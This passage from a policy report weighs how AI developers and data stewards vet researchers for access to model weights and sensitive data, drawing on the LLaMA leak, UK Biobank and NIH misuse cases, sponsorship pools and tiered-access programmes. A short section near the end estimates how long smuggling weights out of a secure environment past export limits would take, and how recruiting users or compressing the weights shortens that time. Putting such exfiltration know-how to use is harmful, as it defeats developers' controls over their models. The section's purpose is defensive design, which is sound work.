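CyberScoop doesn't identify the person who leaked the files, so it's hard to say what went wrong. The leaker could have been an approved researcher, an impostor with a false affiliation, or someone who copied the files from an approved colleague. A stricter check might have stopped an impostor, but if the leaker was a real academic, the affiliation check worked as Meta intended and still didn't prevent the leak.

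LLaMA was also an unusually tempting target. CyberScoop called it the most powerful language model then available to the public, and many people with no harmful purpose would have liked a copy. A specialised model that interests a few hundred laboratories would probably have fewer people trying to leak it. One leak isn't enough to estimate how often affiliation checks fail, but it shows that a developer can't assume approved recipients will keep the weights to themselves.

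### Misuse by approved institutional users

Misuse of controlled research data is much better documented than misuse of model weights. The documented cases involve health and genetic data whose gatekeepers rely heavily on institutions, so they show the kinds of misuse that can occur despite an affiliation check.

In April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank, the British health database, that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) searched more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer participants' records, without names or addresses. It believes nobody bought the records. It linked the listings to hospitals whose research projects it had approved. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, UK Biobank's chief executive told participants that the institutions had signed a contract to keep the data secure.

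The lead researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital reported that a postgraduate had used a colleague's login to export the data. Tongji Hospital's lead researcher said a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account. Neither the postgraduate nor the employee was registered on the project, so UK Biobank had never vetted them. By approving one researcher at each hospital, it had in practice also given access to people who worked nearby.

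The institutions provided some of the accountability that Feldman and colleagues expect. Both hospitals told UK Biobank who was responsible, and UK Biobank banned the hospitals. But UK Biobank could not independently verify their accounts, and its own monitoring had not detected the listings. An independent expert who reviewed the case concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off.

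UK Biobank's most immediate response was to close its online analysis platform to everyone and keep it closed until it could check the files that people export. Those checks can't protect data that researchers have already downloaded. Until 2024, UK Biobank let approved researchers download most of its data, and about 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Some researchers have also accidentally published participants' data online, usually when posting their analysis code on GitHub. A developer that gives out weights has the same problem from the first day, and recipients aren't even expected to delete their copies when a project ends.

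*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) reports a more deliberate case, in which a management professor at Cleveland State University obtained NIH-held genetic and brain data from two studies of children. NIH requires applicants to be tenure-track professors or senior scientists and to have their institution's authorisation. In his first application, the professor said he was studying differences between the sexes. A graduate student working with him had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing the intelligence of racial groups. The professor denies misleading NIH.

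NIH approved his request for the second dataset, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, about a year after it began investigating his use of the first. ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* confirms that he gave NIH misleading information and shared the data with an unauthorised person. It adds that he published no articles using ABCD data himself. The person he shared it with posted material online and in outlets outside mainstream science.

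The affiliation check stopped the professor's ineligible collaborators from applying directly, and British authorities blocked another member of the group from the UK's genetic data because he was not a bona fide researcher. But the group needed only one professor to get access. NIH suspended his access for three years, its most severe penalty at the time, and his university fired him the following year. He told university investigators that he had destroyed the first dataset, but he could not say for certain whether the graduate student had kept a copy.

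Other people lie about having an affiliation. McIntire, citing a former NIH official and the ABCD study's co-director, reports that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained the study's data by faking an affiliation with an American university. NIH says it has since made changes that will prevent such incidents.

These cases don't give a rate of misuse, but NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* counts 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, or about one in 1,100. Many of these were software faults or mistakes by NIH staff rather than misuse, according to NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018), which describes each case. Approved users were responsible for 13 of the 24 cases in the category for research and data access. In seven of these, they had done research that went beyond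 what NIH had approved. In three, they had let unapproved people see the data, through a file-sharing site, a public website and a journal's editorial office. The usual penalty was a suspension of a few months.

Three cases in 42,292 is a low rate, about one in 14,000. The true rate is probably higher, because GAO found that NIH learned of violations from progress reports, whistleblowers and the researchers themselves, and didn't proactively audit researchers' security. NIH recorded another 40 violations between July 2018 and the spring of 2024. The Stack reports that seven of these involved compromised servers, which can happen to an honest recipient. MeriTalk reports that 36 of the 40 concerned restricted data.

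None of this shows that institutional users are more dangerous than independent ones, because NIH's figures cover only people whose institutions had authorised their requests.

### Tracing a leaked copy

UK Biobank identified the hospitals because it could match the records on sale with the data it had given to each project. The identifier in each AlphaFold 3 weights file works similarly, and Google DeepMind says it may keep time-stamped records of downloads to investigate violations. If a copy turned up on a file-sharing site, Google could read the identifier and look up who had requested that file, so recipients who know about the identifier have a good reason to be careful.

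But an identifier leads to the person who received the copy, who may not have leaked it. In both UK Biobank cases with a known culprit, the data led to a project, and someone at the hospital then had to work out who had taken it. In the remaining listing, a screenshot showed identifiers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. When that hospital obtained a dataset from the seller, UK Biobank found that the data had gone to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank has no clear explanation for how the first project's identifiers got into the listing.

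A leaker might also remove the identifier. Two recipients could look for differences between their copies, or someone could convert the file to another format, which might erase the mark. Either method might work on AlphaFold 3, depending on how Google embeds the identifier, which its form does not explain.

Even a perfect identifier helps only after a leak. Alibaba could remove the Xianyu listings because they were all on a marketplace it owned. But once people had begun sharing LLaMA directly with one another, identifying the original leaker would not have recovered any copies.

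Identifiers also weaken one argument for requiring an affiliation. To trace a copy, a developer needs to know who received it, which it could learn by checking an applicant's identity document, without asking about an employer. An employer adds the power to investigate and dismiss. That is a serious threat to someone with a career to protect, but it can be slow. Cleveland State fired the professor in 2022, about three years after NIH had ordered him to stop working with the first dataset.

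### False refusals for each person stopped

Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the benefits of an affiliation check with its costs, but an invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a model's weights and 2,000 of them have no affiliation. Ten applicants intend serious harm, and six of those ten are unaffiliated. An unaffiliated applicant is therefore six times as likely as an affiliated one to intend serious harm (0.3% against 0.05%).

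If the gatekeeper refuses everyone without an affiliation, it stops six dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 1,994 harmless ones, or about 332 for each dangerous applicant stopped. The other four dangerous applicants have an affiliation and receive the weights.

| Dangerous applicants without an affiliation (of 10) | False refusals | False refusals per dangerous person stopped | Dangerous people still admitted |
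|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no likelier than anyone else) | 1,998 | 999 | 8 |
| 6 | 1,994 | 332 | 4 |
| 10 (all of them) | 1,990 | 199 | 0 |

The last row shows the best possible result for the affiliation check, which still wrongly refuses 199 harmless applicants for each dangerous one it stops. The number stays high because dangerous applicants are so rare that almost everyone in any large group is harmless, even if the group is several times riskier than average.

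Whether 332 is too many depends on what each side of the comparison is worth. Let *H* be the average harm prevented by stopping one dangerous person and *c* the average cost of one false refusal. In the main example, the check is worthwhile if

6*H* > 1,994*c*, or *H* > 332*c*.

For a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, *H* might be millions of times larger than *c*, and the harm of turning away 332 researchers would be small by comparison. *H* may be close to zero for an ordinary language model with open rivals of similar quality, because the dangerous applicant can download one of those instead.

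The example also assumes that refused people give up, but a dishonest applicant can type the name of a university. If three of the six got through this way, the gatekeeper would make about 665 false refusals for each person it stopped. The figure might be slightly lower if some harmless applicants lied too, but honest ones would bear nearly all of the burden.

An affiliation check by itself is least useful for the models that are easiest to misuse. For example, a check might reduce the number of dangerous recipients from ten to four. If each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 65% to 34%. If the model makes disaster so easy that each has a 50% chance, the figure falls only from 99.9% to 94%.

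### The chance that someone leaks the weights

A recipient doesn't need to be dangerous to leak a model. They may be careless, or believe on principle that everyone should have it. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose that *p* is one in 10,000. If the gatekeeper approves all 10,000 applicants, the chance of a leak is 63%. If it approves only the 8,000 with an affiliation, the chance is 55%. This is a modest reduction for 2,000 refusals, and refusing 2,000 applicants at random would reduce the risk by the same amount.

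The affiliation check provides much more security if unaffiliated recipients are riskier. If they are ten times as likely to leak the weights as affiliated recipients, the chance of a leak is 94% when everyone is admitted and still 55% when only affiliated recipients are.

| Chance that each affiliated recipient leaks | Affiliated only | Everyone, at equal risk | Everyone, if the unaffiliated are ten times likelier to leak |
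|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 55% | 63% | 94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8% | 10% | 24% |

In the first row, a leak is more likely than not whatever the gatekeeper decides about affiliation. The check is more useful in the second row, where it could reduce the risk from 24% to 8%. NIH's three known cases in about 42,000 approvals are closer to the first row, but they are only a rough guide because genetic data and model weights attract different people, and showing a dataset to a journal editor is different from posting a public link to model weights on 4chan.

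The number of recipients matters at least as much as their affiliations. If each recipient had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights, a developer could approve only about 500 people while keeping the overall risk of a leak below 5%, even if all of them worked at universities.

A leak also reduces the benefit of refusing dangerous people, because they can then download a copy. If there is a 55% chance that the weights leak before these people would have used them, refusing the six who are unaffiliated stops only 2.7 of them on average. The number of false refusals per person stopped rises from 332 to about 740.

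The formula treats each approval as one person with one copy, which describes an independent researcher more accurately than a university laboratory. A laboratory may keep the weights on a shared computing cluster where dozens of people can access them, and the exports from the two Chinese hospitals both involved a colleague's account. An independent researcher usually has fewer colleagues, but also no security staff and perhaps less to lose. It is quite possible that approving someone at a university is riskier than approving an independent researcher.

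### The ratio nobody has measured

Both calculations depend heavily on how much more dangerous, or more likely to leak, unaffiliated recipients are than affiliated ones. The factors of six and ten are invented, and the true ratios could be below one. A gatekeeper that refuses everyone without an affiliation can't measure these ratios, because it never sees what those people would have done with access.

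A trial would have to be very large to settle the matter. If a developer approved 500 unaffiliated researchers for a low-risk model and none misused it, this would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a misuse rate above about 0.6%, which is twice the rate for unaffiliated applicants in the example. The developer would also have to detect any misuse, and UK Biobank and NIH have both had trouble doing that. The result also might not apply to a high-risk model, which would attract different applicants.

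The size of the possible harm is easier to investigate, because a developer can test before release how much a model helps with, for instance, building a biological weapon. If it helps very little, even a high ratio would hardly justify hundreds of false refusals for each person stopped. If it helps a lot, a 55% chance of a leak is far too high, and the developer has to question whether thousands of people should receive the weights at all, whether or not they are affiliated with an institution.

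## Can an institution or a pool of institutions sponsor outside researchers?

A gatekeeper can keep its affiliation requirement and still admit independent researchers if a recognised institution vouches for them. Feldman and colleagues allow this in their scheme for hosted biological design tools. They intend it for visiting scholars, outside collaborators and people with no institution.

The sponsor is an institution that the tool's host already trusts. It vets the outside researcher and the project, submits the access request, and must oversee the work until it ends. Misuse by the researcher would damage the sponsor's standing with the host, just as misuse by its own staff would. Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to whoever adopts the scheme, so an applicant might have no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal it.

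Overseeing the work is harder when the outsider has the weights, because there is no host to notice odd behaviour and warn the sponsor. A sponsor that took supervision seriously would probably keep the weights on its own computers and give the outsider an account there. The outsider could still fine-tune the model and examine its parameters, and wouldn't have to buy hardware. The sponsor would need some way to stop people copying the files out. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, similarly lets researchers use machine learning on official data in its secure research service but doesn't let them export the model files.

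### What a refusal to sponsor means

Feldman and colleagues suggest that a host could treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. This is reasonable if the institution knows the person, has read the proposal and is worried by it. But most refusals would probably happen because nobody in the department has met the applicant, nobody has time to supervise a stranger, or the university's lawyers see a possible loss and no gain.

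Banks, which Feldman and colleagues take as their model, show how this can happen. Some banks have stopped serving whole categories of customers that they associate with money laundering, a practice called de-risking. The US Treasury concluded that the main consideration was profitability, which depends partly on the cost of compliance, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Department releases strategy to address financial derisking* (2023). The Treasury also found that banks were worried about their reputations and unsure what regulators expected, according to Thomson Reuters. Non-profits working in high-risk countries were among the customers hit hardest, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A charity that loses its account this way may have done nothing suspicious. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) objects to the practice in *De-risking*, insisting that banks can manage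 money-laundering risk without dropping whole categories of customers.

An institution's refusal to sponsor an outside researcher may be only weak evidence that the researcher is dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one outside applicant in 1,000 is dangerous, and that institutions refuse 95% of the dangerous applicants and 80% of the harmless ones, mostly for lack of time or contacts. About one in 840 of the refused applicants is then dangerous, which is close to the original one in 1,000, so a gatekeeper learns almost nothing from a refusal in this example. Only about one in 4,000 of the accepted applicants is dangerous, so the gatekeeper can learn a fair amount from an institution's willingness to sponsor someone.

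Putting people on a shared exclusion list because they found no sponsor would therefore be a mistake. A gatekeeper that used refusals at all would need to ask why the institution refused, and to disregard refusals of applications that nobody had read.

### How a sponsorship pool could work

In a sponsorship pool, several institutions would share the work and liability of sponsoring outsiders. The nearest existing proposal, from Longpre and colleagues, is for AI companies to let universities, government bodies and non-profits decide which researchers get access to hosted models. Each partner would authorise its own network of researchers and answer for any misuse traced to its API keys, the codes that identify who is using a hosted model. For weights, the closest equivalent to a key is a unique fingerprint in each copy, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends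 where feasible.

Under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, partners would share the job of approving researchers, but each would bear its own liability. Nobody seems to have proposed a pool of institutions that share liability for model weights, so the design here extends Feldman and colleagues' single-sponsor arrangement to a pool.

Ten universities, for example, could agree on common criteria and let an outside researcher apply once to the pool instead of to each university. Reviewers working for the whole pool would check the applicant's identity, experience and project. One member would then sponsor the researcher and supervise the work, and all ten would share the cost if something went wrong. Rejected applicants would get a reason and could appeal to reviewers who had no part in the decision. Longpre and colleagues similarly recommend that companies that won't delegate decisions publish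 their criteria, reply within a fixed time and justify the outcome.

The members can share legal costs by contract, but they need the gatekeeper's cooperation to share the loss of standing. If a developer suspended all ten universities because of one outsider, pooling would have increased the number of universities penalized from one to ten. The members would want the developer to promise in advance to suspend only the researcher and perhaps the sponsor, unless the pool's own reviewers had been careless.

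Someone also has to pay the reviewers. If 200 people apply each year and each application takes six hours to review, the pool needs 1,200 hours of work, or roughly three-quarters of a full-time job. Having three people review each application independently would raise this to 3,600 hours. Charging applicants would exclude some of the people the pool exists to help, so a funder is a better prospect. NTI already asks funders of biological AI tools to pay for new managed-access platforms where needed, and to offer cheap or free computing to developers who follow managed-access procedures.

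The developer's choice of partners could undo much of this. Longpre and colleagues warn that delegation works badly if companies pick only a few partners or leave out their critics. They propose that NAIRR, a US programme that shares AI resources with researchers, help choose the partners, including academic organisations abroad.

OpenAI's latest programme for outside assessors, which gives access to internal systems but not copies of weights, is narrow in this way. In November 2026 the company announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the access fell far short of what the company had promised, and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. An independent researcher would presumably have to join one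 of the four to take part.

### Sharing the loss

Suppose a university would gain 200 from sponsoring an outsider's project, in whatever units it uses to value a joint paper or a new collaborator. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the outsider misuses the weights, which would cost the university 500,000. Its expected loss is 500, so on average it would end up 300 worse off, and it refuses. (These figures are invented too.)

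If ten universities share any loss equally, the sponsor's expected loss is only 50. It gains 200 from the project, so it now expects to be 150 better off and accepts. But the other nine members also bear an expected loss of 50 each, and they gain nothing from the project. The total expected loss is still 500, so the project is worth approving only if it brings more than 300 in benefits to everyone else, including the researcher and the people who use the results.

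Taking turns doesn't solve this. If each of the ten universities sponsors one such project a year, each gains 200 from its own project and bears 50 for each of the ten projects, 500 in all. Every member is 300 worse off, the same as if it had sponsored its project alone. A funder that cares about the wider benefit would have to make up the difference.

Pooling does reduce the worst loss each member could face. A small college might refuse even a project worth 600 to it because it couldn't survive a loss of 500,000, however unlikely, but it might well survive a 50,000 share of that loss. A pool is therefore more useful to institutions that fear one ruinous loss than to those that gain too little from sponsoring outsiders.

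Sharing the loss also weakens the incentive to vet people carefully. Suppose a thorough check costs 50 and halves the chance of misuse, which cuts the total expected loss by 250. The check is worth doing, but a sponsor that bears only a tenth of the loss would spend 50 to save itself 25. Insurers address this by making the policyholder pay part of each claim, and a pool could do the same by making the sponsor bear a larger share of the loss than the other members.

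| Sponsor's share of any loss | Sponsor's expected result without the check | With the check | Sponsor's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no pool) | −300 | −100 | Refuse |
| 30% | +50 | +75 | Accept and check |
| 10% (equal shares) | +150 | +125 | Accept without checking |

With a 30% share, the sponsor accepts the project and has a reason to check it. The benefit others need to get from the project falls from 300 to 100, because the check prevents more expected harm than it costs.

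The pool could also pay for the check centrally, since spending 50 saves its ten members a total of 250. But central reviewers see only the application, while the sponsor might notice six months later that the researcher has stopped working on the approved project. The sponsor should therefore probably keep a larger share of the loss, even if the pool does the initial vetting.

### PhysioNet's references

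PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, requires much less than sponsorship. Most of its data is open to anyone, but some datasets, such as the hospital records in MIMIC, require approval. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* describes two checks. Staff review the applicant's identity and reason for wanting the data, and may email a reference the applicant has named. The applicant also completes a course on research with human data. The course is free to people anywhere who register as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology Affiliates", a label that exists for this purpose and doesn't require a post at MIT.

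A reference is easier to find than a sponsor. PhysioNet asks the reference to reply to an email, and its instructions list no duty to supervise the applicant or pay for any harm. A former professor or co-author might do this for an independent researcher even when no university would accept liability for them. The gatekeeper gets less assurance from a reference than from a sponsor, because the reference has little to lose.

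PhysioNet also still checks affiliation to some extent. It advises applicants to add an institutional email address, or to link a profile on the researcher register ORCID that shows where they work. Lyrasis, a non-profit that supports ORCID's use in the United States, reports that linked profiles let PhysioNet's staff verify people much faster. An applicant with no institution can create an ORCID profile but has no current employer to list on it.

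Approval usually takes one or two weeks, but the staff have repeatedly fallen behind. PhysioNet (2020) stopped taking new applications from mid-December until January 4, 2021, to clear a backlog. PhysioNet (2022) warned of delays of up to 45 days. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) again told applicants to expect significant delays, this time because of staffing changes in the research group that runs the reviews. A pool that relied on one member's staff would be vulnerable to the same delays. A pool with reviewers at several universities could move applications to another team when one was short-staffed.

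### The UK's accredited researchers

For official data, the UK approves the researcher separately from the project, and its criteria for researchers don't mention an employer. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) requires either a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. Applicants must also complete any compulsory training, sign a declaration and normally agree to appear on a public register. Accreditation lasts five years, and anyone refused it can appeal.

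ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) counts more than 6,000 accredited researchers in the scheme, about 1,900 of them active at any time on roughly 800 projects. A pool could borrow the scheme's practice of checking a person once and accepting the result for several years, which would save much of the six hours when the same researcher applied again.

The UK also has a form of sponsorship for people who don't yet qualify. They can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited researcher agrees to supervise all their projects and accept responsibility if they break the rules. But according to the ONS, the supervisor must work for the same organisation, so this helps junior employees but not outsiders.

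Institutions are also involved when an accredited person asks for data. The ONS's account form asks for an organisation's name and an email address at that organisation. UK Data Service's *Apply to access ONS data* says that, with a few exceptions, its controlled datasets are open only to people who are physically in the UK and affiliated with a UK organisation that will take legal responsibility for them. A senior officer of the organisation has to countersign the agreement, and a researcher who changes employer needs a new one. An unaffiliated statistician in Leeds could therefore meet every published condition for accreditation and still be unable to use most of this data, because she has no organisation to take legal responsibility for her.

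Project review is shared, somewhat as it would be in a pool. Three members of a national panel, at least one of them independent, consider each project, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. In the year to September 2026, the median wait for project approval at the ONS was 50 working days, including time the researchers spent answering queries. The median wait for data after approval was another 17 working days. Such a delay may be tolerable for a three-year study, but a researcher who wants to test a new language model might find that its developer has replaced it by then.

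Universities also share secure rooms called SafePods, which the ONS says are open to all accredited researchers with a project in its secure service. A sponsorship pool could offer similar access to weights by putting a few suitable machines at member universities and letting approved outsiders book them.

### Sponsors for researchers in the Global South

This helps a researcher in Accra only if somebody is willing to sponsor her. Developers would most readily accept well-known universities in the United States and Europe as sponsors, but those universities have little reason to take on a stranger they would have to supervise from another continent. They would mostly sponsor people their staff had met at conferences or worked with.

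The UK scheme is also closed to her. ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation, which closed in October 2026, proposed new criteria that would require two years of research experience instead of three but explicitly prohibit all access from outside the UK.

A university in a researcher's own region is better placed to judge her. Its staff can meet her, ring her former supervisor and read work that isn't in English. But the developer may not recognise this university either. Under single-institution sponsorship, support from a good but little-known university in Kumasi would do little to help her get access.

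A pool could solve this problem if the developer agreed to recognise it as a whole. The university in Kumasi would apply the common criteria, and the pool's reviewers would check a sample of its decisions, more closely at first. The developer would have to assess one organisation instead of every university in West Africa. The better-known members would have to be willing to risk their reputations for the others, and they might reasonably ask for an audit before admitting a new member.

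Equal shares would be unfair in such a pool, because a bill for 50,000 might be a small expense for a rich university but a year's research budget for a poor one. Members could pay in proportion to their income, or a funder could cover the poorer members' shares. Using a funder is simpler, but a sponsor that pays nothing has less reason to supervise carefully, so the poorer members should probably still pay something.

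Research networks such as Masakhane, the online community for African languages, could recommend independent researchers and help review their projects while a university in the pool acted as the legal sponsor. The network's members may know a researcher's work better than any university does, but a volunteer network usually can't pay damages and has no secure computers of its own to put the weights on. Somebody would have to check that members weren't just recommending their friends.

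No sponsor can waive sanctions law. Feldman and colleagues expect a sponsoring institution to check the US government's lists before it vouches for a researcher. An American university that sponsored a researcher in Tehran would be bound by the same embargo as the developer, and the developer could not lawfully get around it by sending the weights through a German university.

A sponsor can still help when a gatekeeper has refused a researcher out of caution and the law didn't require the refusal. If the researcher is an Iranian citizen living in Nairobi, a Kenyan university could confirm where she works and keep the weights on its own machines there. This would give the developer evidence that the files weren't going to Iran.

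## Can tiered access and case-by-case exceptions reduce unfair refusals?

Under tiered access, checks grow stricter as the model's risk and the depth of access increase, so a researcher who can't find a sponsor may still get a model when the risk is low. NTI's framework is the most detailed scheme of this kind. It covers AI tools trained on biological data, but developers of language, image and other models could borrow its structure.

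### NTI's four risk levels

NTI sorts tools into levels by how much they could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. Ideally, biosecurity experts would assess each tool, but NTI accepts that many developers have no such experts to ask and offers the levels as a starting point.

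| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model, including weights | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
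| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Hosting a tool lowers the requirements by one level, because the host can watch how people use it. For downloaded copies, the licence at level 2 allows recipients to share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 it prohibits sharing.

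The checks are cumulative. Level 2 requires a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Level 3 adds a call or an identity document, evidence that the applicant is part of the scientific community, and a training module on misuse if one exists. Level 4 adds documents about the project. DNA companies ask for even more when a customer orders a sensitive sequence, often including a biosafety officer's signature.

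### One researcher at all four levels

Suppose a computational biologist left her university last year and now works alone. She has published two papers and contributes to an open-source bioinformatics project. At level 1, she simply downloads the weights.

At level 2 she needs an affiliation, but NTI accepts participation in a relevant group as evidence, so the open-source project might be enough. NTI also lists a "reasonable explanation of affiliation", which most obviously helps a lecturer whose college doesn't provide email addresses. It is less clear whether it helps someone who explains that she has no affiliation.

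At level 3 she can show her passport, and her published papers connect her to the scientific community. If she had published nothing, a profile on the researcher register ORCID or participation in conferences could serve instead. If those didn't satisfy the reviewer, NTI would let them consider a reasonable explanation from her in place of a credential. She still has to pass the affiliation check from level 2.

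Level 4 is much harder for her. NTI lists three kinds of evidence for a project: a grant or other funding document, institutional support or oversight, and contact with another person at the institution who knows the plans. The last two depend on her having an institution, and NTI doesn't list an explanation as a substitute. It also doesn't say how many of the three she needs. Under the same framework, one gatekeeper could accept a personal grant and another could refuse her for lack of institutional support, though a sponsor could provide that support.

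If the researcher only needs a hosted copy, she faces the checks for the next level down. For the most dangerous tools, she must show her passport and her papers, and a reviewer must be willing to count the open-source project as an affiliation.

Level 1 probably prevents the most false refusals, because it has no check and so no one can be wrongly refused. NTI expects fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower ones. A developer who applied the same reasoning to SAM 3, Meta's image model, might well conclude that it didn't need a request form.

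### Hosted access to OpenAI's biology models

Hosted access spares poorer researchers the cost of hardware and lets a gatekeeper admit someone first and investigate later. NTI's interviewees suggested that a host could monitor the number and pattern of queries and ask only unusually heavy users for further verification. But many hosted services still don't permit work on a model's internals, and a company can restrict a hosted model to institutions as easily as it can restrict a download.

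OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives approved users more detailed answers on biological topics that could be used for good or harm. It is open only to "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI". These institutions request an application through their account representative, and independent researchers don't have one.

A second programme, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, has a public application form but similar limits. Applicants need a verifiable affiliation, authority to apply on their organisation's behalf and a research purpose that fits its mission. The organisation must name someone to monitor insider threats, must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and must cover certain costs if misuse harms a third party. These terms are fairly easy for a drug company to meet but would be hard for a two-person laboratory.

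OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company first limited it to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a plan that gives academic laboratories free seats, but only at US universities. A laboratory at the University of Ghana would need its institution to have a business or enterprise agreement. Without one, it could still use OpenAI's plugin, which is open to anyone and connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 biology databases and tools.

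### From Project Glasswing to individual applicants

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme also favoured organisations at first but has since opened to individuals. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

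Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. They were especially worried about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software, which outside specialists may understand better than the large vendors. They asked for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

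In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people. The company declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) lists India among the countries, but without the full list, outsiders can't tell how well the programme covered Africa or Latin America. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, far more than it could pick by hand.

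In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three tiers, the *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access, for work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities, is open to organisations and individuals, including independent researchers. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, or Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids. The former Glasswing members are in the Specialized tier, where Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

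Individuals who want Defense Access need a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. They must also describe their security work and accept the terms, but they don't need an employer. Anthropic aims to reply within two days. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, but six months later independent researchers could apply for a newer Mythos model.

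This is good evidence that tiers can give people excluded by an affiliation check a way to get access, at least for hosted models. It is weaker evidence for weights, because Anthropic relies partly on monitoring users and being able to withdraw their access.

Individuals still can't reach the two upper tiers, however strong their record. Anthropic is more flexible with small testing firms. A firm without the usual industry credentials can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic could set similar criteria for experienced individuals.

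An applicant's location can also matter. In an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone could divert the organisation's access or compel it to share. These concerns are reasonable, but they could count against every applicant in a country even if the rules don't name that country.

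### Research credits

Some companies subsidise research use of their hosted models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers 10,000 seats, free at the standard level, to scientists around the world, but only a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit research institution can register a team. The company's AI for Science programme is more accessible to independent researchers because any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project.

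Anthropic's rules for those credits exclude legal residents of Iran, Cuba, China, Russia, Myanmar and several other places. Excluding all residents of China seems stricter than sanctions law requires. Anthropic's decisions are final, and the rules provide no appeal.

OpenAI relies more on institutions. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* ties credits to the affiliation on the approved application, and a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again. Through its largest academic programme, OpenAI plans to give 100,000 researchers free access by the end of 2027, but only at institutions it selects. The first include the Institute for Advanced Study in the United States and the École normale supérieure in France. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, examines ten programmes, all from American or Canadian organisations, although some accept applicants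 from elsewhere.

Credits pay for use but don't necessarily lift a model's restrictions. Anthropic still limits biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models while it sets up a separate access programme for life scientists.

### Studying weights without downloading them

Like a sponsor, a developer or platform could also run a secure environment where researchers examine or fine-tune weights without downloading them. NTI suggests this for tools at levels 3 and 4.

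Bucknall and Trager recommend giving researchers the minimum access their work needs. Someone using the logit lens needs to read a model's internal values, and someone testing whether fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards needs a private copy to alter, but neither needs to download the weights.

The host still has to control what users export. Suppose it lets each user export 100 megabytes of results a day. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so smuggling it out in the results would take 160 days. At 810 gigabytes, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 22 years. A thief could shorten these times by recruiting other users or compressing the weights. Compressing them to a quarter of their size would cut the times to 40 days and about five and a half years.

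An export limit therefore protects large models much better than small ones. This suits language models, because the largest are usually the most capable, but a small biological model could be dangerous. For a model like that, the host would probably need a person to inspect each export.

Such an environment is expensive to run, and NTI's interviewees also raised concerns about trust. Researchers abroad might find it difficult to take part in a platform run by a US government laboratory. One interviewee thought some scientists would hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests led to funding cuts or intimidation. A secure environment can also restrict access by country, as the UK's official statistics service would if it adopted its proposed ban on access from abroad.

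### What a workable exception needs

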